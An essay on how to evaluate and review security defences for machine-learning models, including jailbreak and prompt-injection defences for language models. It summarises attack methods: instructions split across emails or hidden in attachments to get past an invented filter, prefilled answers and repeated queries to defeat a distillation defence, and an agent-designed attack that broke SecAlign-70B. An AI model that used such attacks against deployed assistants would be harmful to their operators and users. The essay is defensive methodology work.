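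Machine unlearning shows how a well-defined problem can become vague. The original task, which has exact solutions, was to remove the influence of one training example, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen it. With language models, the goal became to remove whole topics, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can say exactly where one ends and the other begins, and the attacker may now retrain the model as well as question it. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully scoped problems, they have little hope of solving broader and vaguer ones.

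Rando and colleagues also report the opposite view, that researchers are right to tackle unbounded attackers directly. Researchers always knew that $\ell_p$ budgets were a simplification, and studied them because the problem was still hard enough to drive progress. On this view, the problems look messier now because researchers have finally turned to real security. People who think the field is advancing can also point out that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues answer that this may be true of typical attacks, but that protection against the worst ones has barely improved.

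The history of image classifiers supports each side in part. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has risen from 44% to about 74% since 2018, while jailbreaks have no comparably clear measurement. But the methods behind such gains did not seem to transfer to other problems, and a real problem may be solvable without solving the bounded one. CaMeL, for example, limits the damage from prompt injections without making the language model any harder to fool. Studying bounded problems is therefore probably the better way to gain understanding, but it is much less clear that it is the better way to improve security.

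Authors could also misuse the distinction between practical and scientific papers by presenting a defence with no plausible use as science. To prevent this, reviewers could expect a scientific paper to explain why a defence works or fails, in addition to reporting better results.

### Telling an honest restriction from an evasive one

A reviewer can ask four questions about any restriction in a threat model:

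1. Does it limit what attackers can do, or only how they go about it? Only the first kind is legitimate.
2. What keeps a real attacker within it? The answer may be a barrier, such as a cap on queries, or evidence that attackers currently behave this way, in which case the claim is only about the present. If there is no answer, the paper may still be useful as science but shouldn't promise security.
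3. Did the authors use the strongest attack they could find within it, including anything an attacker can do for free?
4. Did they report what happens just outside it?

A restriction that fails either of the first two questions is an evasive basis for a security claim, even if the authors did not intend to mislead. The last two questions test whether the authors have justified the remaining claim.

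The first example is a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, which Gilmer and colleagues praise as a model of good practice. Spammers were deliberately misspelling words that filters associate with spam, and this filter was designed to catch those messages anyway. It passes the first question, even though it targets only one trick, because the restriction describes a class of messages and the filter has to recognise them however the spammer chooses the misspellings. It passes the second because real spammers were using the trick at the time. They could still switch to another, so the claim could go out of date, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that the filter would still make mistakes in the worst case. Answering the third question requires testing the filter on misspellings designed to defeat it, and answering the fourth requires results on spam that uses other tricks.

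Antidistillation sampling is a defence against distillation, in which an attacker sends many questions to a company's language model and trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers. The defence alters the answers by favouring words that are likely to make the student worse. In the original test, the attacker sent each of 5,231 maths problems once and trained the student on the answers without editing them. The defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also reduced the accuracy of the company's own model by 20%.

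*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examined these assumptions. The limit of one query per problem restricts what the attacker can do, so it passes the first question but fails the second. Because the defence makes the company's model less accurate, ordinary customers will ask again when they get a wrong answer, and an attacker can do the same. With twice as many queries as problems, Libon and colleagues recovered almost all of the student's lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings they tested.

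The assumption that the attacker trains on unedited answers fails the first question, because it restricts only the attacker's method. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, which an attacker can delete without extra queries or any knowledge of the defence. At all five settings, deleting them was enough to make the student more accurate than it was before any distillation. The original evaluation had therefore overstated the protection, even within its own threat model.

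A threat model may also assume that customers cannot write the beginning of the model's answer, but whether this is accurate depends on the provider. DeepSeek lets customers do this, while Anthropic removed the feature from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models. When Libon and colleagues started every answer with the word "First", the student's accuracy rose by about five more percentage points. The assumption would be accurate for the newer Claude models, but for DeepSeek it would exclude something that any customer can do.

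## Proposals for rewarding partial coverage and stated failure modes

Reviewers can tell an honest restriction from an evasive one only if the paper describes it properly, and authors have little reason to describe it properly if doing so gets their papers rejected. Zhang calls for better incentives for defence research but leaves open how to create them. Other researchers and a few venues have been more specific.

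### What authors could report

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues include a checklist for people who evaluate defences. These items matter most for a partial defence:

| What authors report | What a reviewer learns | Main cost to the authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A precise threat model | Which attacks would count as a break | The claim looks smaller |
| Attack success, plotted until the defence fails | How much protection there is, and whether the attack works at all | Computing time |
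| Their own attempts to break the defence | How hard anyone has tried | Weeks of work that may end the project |
| Code and trained models | Whether the results survive somebody else's attack | Tidying the code, and a higher risk of a public break |

Plotting results up to the point of failure is easy for image classifiers, because the perturbation budget can serve as the horizontal axis and every attack should succeed once the budget is large enough. Language models have no such budget, so authors would have to use something like attempts or hours spent. The end of the curve is also harder to interpret. Schwinn and colleagues point out that even attackers with no limits often fail to break a language model without a lot of manual work. If attack success levels off at 60%, the defence may be stopping the rest, or the attack may just be weak.

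Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks on authors' attacks against their own defences. If doubling the number of attack steps raises the success rate, the attack had not finished. Authors should also try the attack on a version of the model without the defence, and try any new attack on older defences that others have already broken. These last two checks, like Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-failure test, show that the attack can succeed against at least some models.

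Nasr and colleagues advise people who build language-model defences to spend some time attacking them by hand, since they are often in the best position to find the weaknesses. On a selection of tasks and defences in their 2025 study, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. A reviewer cannot verify that authors spent 200 hours on manual attacks, so a log of what they tried and how well it worked would be more useful.

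Releasing code helps most if it is easy to use. Carlini and colleagues want a single command that runs the whole defence on one input. Authors often don't have one, because they wrote their code to process thousands of inputs quickly. The released model should also be the one in the paper, since results on a different model are hard to compare. For language models, Nasr and colleagues add that people should be able to type in attacks themselves.

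Of the four items, venues have gone furthest in adopting code release. NeurIPS encourages it, and the 2027 USENIX Security Symposium requires authors to give reviewers their code or explain why they cannot. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines do not specifically require the other three items from defence papers, but reviewers can ask for them under the general rule that evidence must support the claims.

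Carlini and colleagues warn readers to "not directly follow this list", which is a reason not to make the whole checklist a requirement at a venue. They call its items neither necessary nor sufficient. Some of the strongest defences of the time, including the best-known form of adversarial training, did not satisfy all of them. It is also easy to satisfy an item without learning anything, for example by reporting two attacks that are almost identical apart from their starting point, or by running a gradient-free attack on a randomised defence. In 2019, gradient-free attacks worked badly on randomised defences whether or not the defence was any good.

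The list also dates from 2019. Carlini and colleagues expected the common mistakes to change and planned to update it. A reviewer who applied the original list to a chatbot filter would check for several image-specific problems and could miss an unreliable automatic judge. The list is therefore more useful as a source of questions for reviewers than as a form for authors to fill in.

### A rewritten abstract

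The following abstract is invented, but its style is common:

> We present Latchkey, a robust defence against prompt injection. It blocks 99.6% of attacks on a standard benchmark and keeps AI assistants secure against malicious instructions without making them less useful.

A reviewer can do very little with this. If they get an instruction past Latchkey by hiding it in an attachment, the authors can reply that they never meant to cover attachments. Here is a version with a scoped claim and two stated failure modes:

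> Latchkey checks each email before an assistant program reads it. We assume an attacker who knows how Latchkey works and can write anything in an email. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends a message its user did not ask for. With the strongest attack we found, one email succeeded 0.25% of the time, 50 emails 12% and 1,000 emails 92%. Without Latchkey, one email succeeded 40% of the time. Latchkey wrongly blocks 1.5% of ordinary emails. It fails in two known cases. If the assistant reads several emails together, an attacker can split an instruction between them, and one attempt succeeds 35% of the time. Latchkey also does not read attachments, so if the assistant opens them, one attempt succeeds 38% of the time. We provide our code, a log of our attacks and a web page where anyone can try their own.

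The reviewer can now test the main claim. Suppose they write a new attack email on the web page and it works in 3 of 100 trials. If the true success rate were 0.25%, three or more successes would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the claim is almost certainly false.

They can also examine the numbers. If each email succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ emails succeeds is

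$$1-(1-0.0025)^n,$$

which is 12% for 50 emails and 92% for 1,000. These are exactly the figures in the abstract, so the reviewer should ask whether the authors' attacker learned anything from the emails that failed. If not, the 12% is probably too low.

The stated failure modes help too. They show that the authors' attack can succeed 35% to 38% of the time when it gets around Latchkey, so the attack isn't simply broken. Anyone who runs an email assistant can also act on them by turning off attachments and making the program read one email at a time. The operator controls both restrictions because they concern what the assistant does, not which tricks the attacker chooses.

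The honest abstract makes Latchkey look much worse, though. It contains a 92% failure rate and two situations in which the defence is nearly useless, while the original contains one impressive number. A reviewer who compared the two without thinking hard might well prefer the original.

### Rules for reviewers

When NeurIPS introduced its paper checklist, it announced that reviewers would receive guidance to reward rather than punish authors for being open about limitations (NeurIPS, 2021). In the next year's checklist, it acknowledged that authors might fear rejection for complete honesty, but warned that it could be worse if reviewers found the limitations themselves (NeurIPS, 2022). It also promised to instruct reviewers "to not penalize honesty concerning limitations". This rule is still in the NeurIPS handbook for 2026.

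ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for computational linguistics conferences, makes authors the same promise in the same words. It also requires a "Limitations" section that does not count towards the page limit. This small addition is sensible because at NeurIPS, every sentence about a failure mode in the main text takes up part of the nine pages that authors could use to describe their successes.

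These rules take almost no effort to follow, but they protect less than they seem to. A reviewer can obey them and still reject Latchkey by saying that the problem is the 92%, not the authors' honesty about it. The rules help only if the reviewer would otherwise have believed the vaguer paper. It is also hard to check whether reviewers follow them. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors agree, and if reviewers did punish honesty, they probably did so mostly in reviews of rejected papers.

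*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers continuously, deals with the size of a claim more directly. Its *Acceptance Criteria* give most weight to whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. If it does not, the authors can run more experiments or reduce the claims. The other criterion is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. On the review form, reviewers have to answer yes or no to the question about evidence and explain why.

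Judging a paper by whether its evidence supports its claims is close to what Carlini wanted in 2020, and TMLR already does it. The original Latchkey abstract would have to drop the claim that assistants are "secure", and the scoped version could pass even though the defence often fails. However, the abstract could also narrow its claim until it said only that Latchkey blocks 99.6% of a fixed list of known attacks. That would be true and well supported, but it would let the defenders choose the attacks. TMLR's reviewers could then reject the paper only by judging that nobody should find it interesting, which is more subjective.

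NeurIPS made a related change in 2026. Authors now choose a contribution type for their paper, and NeurIPS gives reviewers different guidance for each. None of the types is meant for defences, but several could suit one:

| Contribution type | What reviewers look for | A defence paper that might fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | Correct arguments and reasonable assumptions; experiments are optional | A new proof of robustness |
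| Use-Inspired | A real need outside the research community, and a comparison with common methods that don't use machine learning | A filter for one company's spam, or a detector for suspicious queries |
| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea with strong support, too broad to validate fully in one paper | An unusual defence tested on small models |
| Negative Results | A surprising failure, with an analysis of why it happened | Evidence that a widely trusted defence does not work |

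Use-Inspired looks like the best place for many narrow defences. Its guidance rules out artificial problems, which answers the objection about threat models with no real attacker, and it encourages unusual datasets if the use justifies them. Comparison with ordinary methods would also be healthy. A query detector, for example, would have to do better than a limit on how many queries each customer may send. But Use-Inspired would not help a paper with a modest improvement in robust accuracy under the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, which would still compete as a General paper.

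NeurIPS (2026) does not let authors change a paper's type after submission, so they bear the risk of choosing badly. Under the handbook, NeurIPS may also reject two submissions by the same authors if publishing one would make the other too incremental, which gives some protection against splitting one project into several narrow papers.

### Places to publish failures

Reviewers will always miss some bad defences. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, argue that conferences have no robust way to correct the record when that happens. They want conferences to create a prominent track for papers that challenge earlier research. Their paper includes an example submission about a paper that ICLR 2025 selected for a talk.

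Large re-tests of defences can already get into the main programme. ICML, for example, published Athalye and colleagues' study of nine ICLR defences. A new track would matter more to someone who has carefully broken one little-known defence. It would mean extra work for reviewers, who would have to check refutations as carefully as any other paper. The first re-test of Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows why this is necessary, because it used an attack that could change pictures by ten times as much as the defence's threat model allowed.

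The proposal appeared in the NeurIPS 2025 position paper track, and NeurIPS included it in a panel discussion on research integrity. No leading machine-learning conference appears to have created a track with that name by late 2026. The closest equivalent is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an experiment in repeating published results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the challenge would become an official NeurIPS track and that careful work that failed to reproduce a result would count as much as a confirmation.

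This track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), a study must concern work published in leading machine-learning conferences or journals since 2025, and TMLR must accept the study first. A re-test of Sabre would not qualify, because that defence appeared at a security conference in 2024.

Reproducing a result also doesn't establish that it is right. Someone who carefully repeated the original evaluation of thermometer encoding might well have got 80% accuracy again, although a stronger attack reduces that accuracy to 30%. NeurIPS welcomes studies that test the limits of a published claim, so a re-test with a new attack should be eligible if it is presented that way.

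Authors who break their own defence before publishing it may find the failure hard to publish. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) say they think researchers respect failures of existing methods more than failures of new ones, and publish them more often. If nobody hears about failures of new methods, other people may repeat them. Researchers do seem to have repeated the mistake of gradient masking, although most of them did publish, because they thought their defences worked.

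The outlets for such failures have been small. Karl and colleagues mention two workshops and an online journal that had not been very active in recent years. NeurIPS now has the Negative Results type, but it requires a result that contradicts a popular belief, and after so many broken defences, few reviewers would be surprised by another. NeurIPS also lets researchers make their rejected papers public, marked as rejected, which takes less effort and at least leaves a record.

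A modest chance of publishing failures could change how authors test. As before, let $p$ be the chance that a defence is sound, $a$ the chance of acceptance after weak testing, and $b$ the chance for a sound defence after proper testing. If a venue accepts well-analysed failures with probability $c$, proper testing improves the authors' chances when

$$pb + (1-p)c > a.$$

With the earlier invented values of 20% for $p$, 25% for $a$ and 50% for $b$, $c$ must be above about 19%, so the venue would have to accept only about one in five of these papers. But if authors value a workshop paper a fifth as much as a conference paper, the workshop would have to accept about 94% of these papers. Small workshops are therefore unlikely to change many people's behaviour on their own.

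Preregistration would go further by requiring authors to submit their threat model and testing plan before they had any results, so they couldn't choose the threat model's limits afterwards to suit the defence. If a venue also promised to publish whatever they found, they would still get a publication if the defence failed. Karl and colleagues report that preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, and they think this is partly because the field moves quickly and researchers need flexibility. Defences are also harder to preregister because a good adaptive attack depends on what its designer learns while attacking. Authors could register the threat model and the definition of success in advance, but not a complete list of attacks.

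### Simpler shared benchmarks

Claims are hard to compare if each paper sets its own scope. Schwinn and colleagues want language model researchers to agree on smaller problems they can measure reliably. They recommend testing one type of harm at a time, using models that anyone can download, and keeping public leaderboards.

As an example of the current confusion, Schwinn and colleagues cite a benchmark that counts reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, alongside other harmful output. Some developers never tried to stop their models from doing this. A low overall score could therefore mean that a model is easy to attack or that its developer had a different policy, and separate scores would distinguish the two. They also cite research in which language models used to judge harmfulness often did only slightly better than random guessing. Researchers could avoid some of these errors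 by starting with harms that ordinary software can recognise, such as the leak of a particular password.

Much of the burden would fall on academics. Breaking a famous commercial model attracts more attention than a careful result on a small open one, and somebody has to maintain the leaderboard. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow benchmark also leaves out a lot, and they present narrow tests as an addition to broader ones.

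The more serious danger is that developers will build defences to pass the test. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A leaderboard for language models would therefore need to accept new attacks as well as new defences, and lower a defence's score whenever somebody finds a stronger attack against it. RobustBench already does something similar for image classifiers.

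Language-model researchers have shared benchmarks, including AgentDojo, but no agreed way of using them. Nasr and colleagues found no common evaluation procedure for the twelve defences they tested. They mostly followed each paper's own method, and warn that the resulting numbers are not necessarily comparable. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) propose a machine-readable format for describing evaluations, because checklists and manual checking take too much effort to use at scale. The format could help with cases like the guardrail whose measured benefit depended on the text in one internal slot, if authors recorded that text.

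### Re-testing by AI agents

All of these proposals would work better if re-testing took little effort. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence required its own careful attack, but this is no longer true in general.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether unaided AI agents, language models that can write and run code, could break defences of image classifiers. The agents broke 87% of the defences that resembled homework exercises and 37% of those from real research. The first version of the study, a few months earlier, reported 13% for the real ones. According to Carlini's published logs, the agents used models no newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. Much stronger models have come out since, so 37% is probably well below what agents can do now.

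Agents have also made progress against language-model defences. Crosley, in *AI Agent Research*, describes a March 2026 paper in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, developed new attack algorithms without human help. Its best attack succeeded every time against SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained to resist prompt injections, while the best existing method succeeded 56% of the time. The important change is that an agent designed the attack. The model's weakness was already known, since Nasr and colleagues had reached a 96% success rate against Meta's defence in a different test.

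For a reviewer, a successful automated attack is very informative. The agent can hand over the pictures that fool the model, and the reviewer only has to check that they are within the budget and get the wrong label. A failed attack is much less informative. Suppose a conference receives 75 defences, of which 15 are sound:

| Share of unsound defences the agent breaks | Unsound defences left | Share of the survivors that are sound |
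| --- | --- | --- |
| No agent | 60 | 20% |
| 37% | 38 | 28% |
| 90% | 6 | 71% |

At 37%, the agent would save reviewers a lot of work, but most of the defences that survived it would still be unsound. Even if the rate were 90%, reviewers should not treat survival as proof that a defence is sound.

It also matters who runs the agent. Authors could run it before submission, and the honest ones would catch many of their own mistakes. But they could also keep adjusting a defence until the agent failed to break it. If the agent catches 90% of unsound defences and the authors try ten independent unsound variants, there is a 65% chance that it misses at least one. Nasr and colleagues similarly warn that defenders should not treat automated attacks as a target. A conference could reduce the problem by running its own test after submission, with a different agent or more computing time than the authors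 used.

NeurIPS bars reviewers from using unapproved language models, so they can't run an attack agent on a submitted defence on their own initiative. The conference would have to approve an agent or run one centrally, pay for the computing, and require every author to submit working code. As of late 2026, no leading venue appears to have made automated attacks a standard part of reviewing defences. However, the NeurIPS reproducibility track accepts studies that use AI tools to check published work, so a researcher could run an agent on every defence from a recent conference and publish the results there.

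If re-testing becomes easy enough, it would also weaken the case for demanding broad claims. Reviewers would no longer have to use the breadth of a defence's claims as a rough sign of its quality, because they could find out how well a modest defence works. The agent would still need a definition of success, which the scoped version of the Latchkey abstract includes and the original lacks.

### The same standards for attack papers

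Venues could also respond to Zhang's complaint about unequal standards by demanding more of attack papers. Zhang cites a survey on membership inference against language models, according to which many attack papers claim strong results despite weak methods.

Most of the reporting rules for defences have an obvious counterpart for attacks. An attack paper can specify what access the attacker needs, who might realistically have it, and where the attack stops working. For example, researchers who reconstruct private data from a shared model update could report results for updates based on 1, 8 and 64 training examples, and keep increasing the number until the attack fails. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had just exploited a weakness in the automatic scoring. Other attack papers could do the same for at least a sample.

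The standard should still depend on the claim. It would be pointless to make someone who has broken one published defence prove that the attack also works on other models, but someone who says that hospitals or banks are in danger should have to support that. Demanding too much could also delay warnings about real vulnerabilities, and some of the harm would fall on the people who use the affected systems.

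Releasing the adversarial examples would be an easy first step. Anyone with the images could have found the budget error in the first re-test of Ensemble Everything Everywhere within minutes. The USENIX rule on sharing code and data with reviewers already applies to both attack and defence papers.
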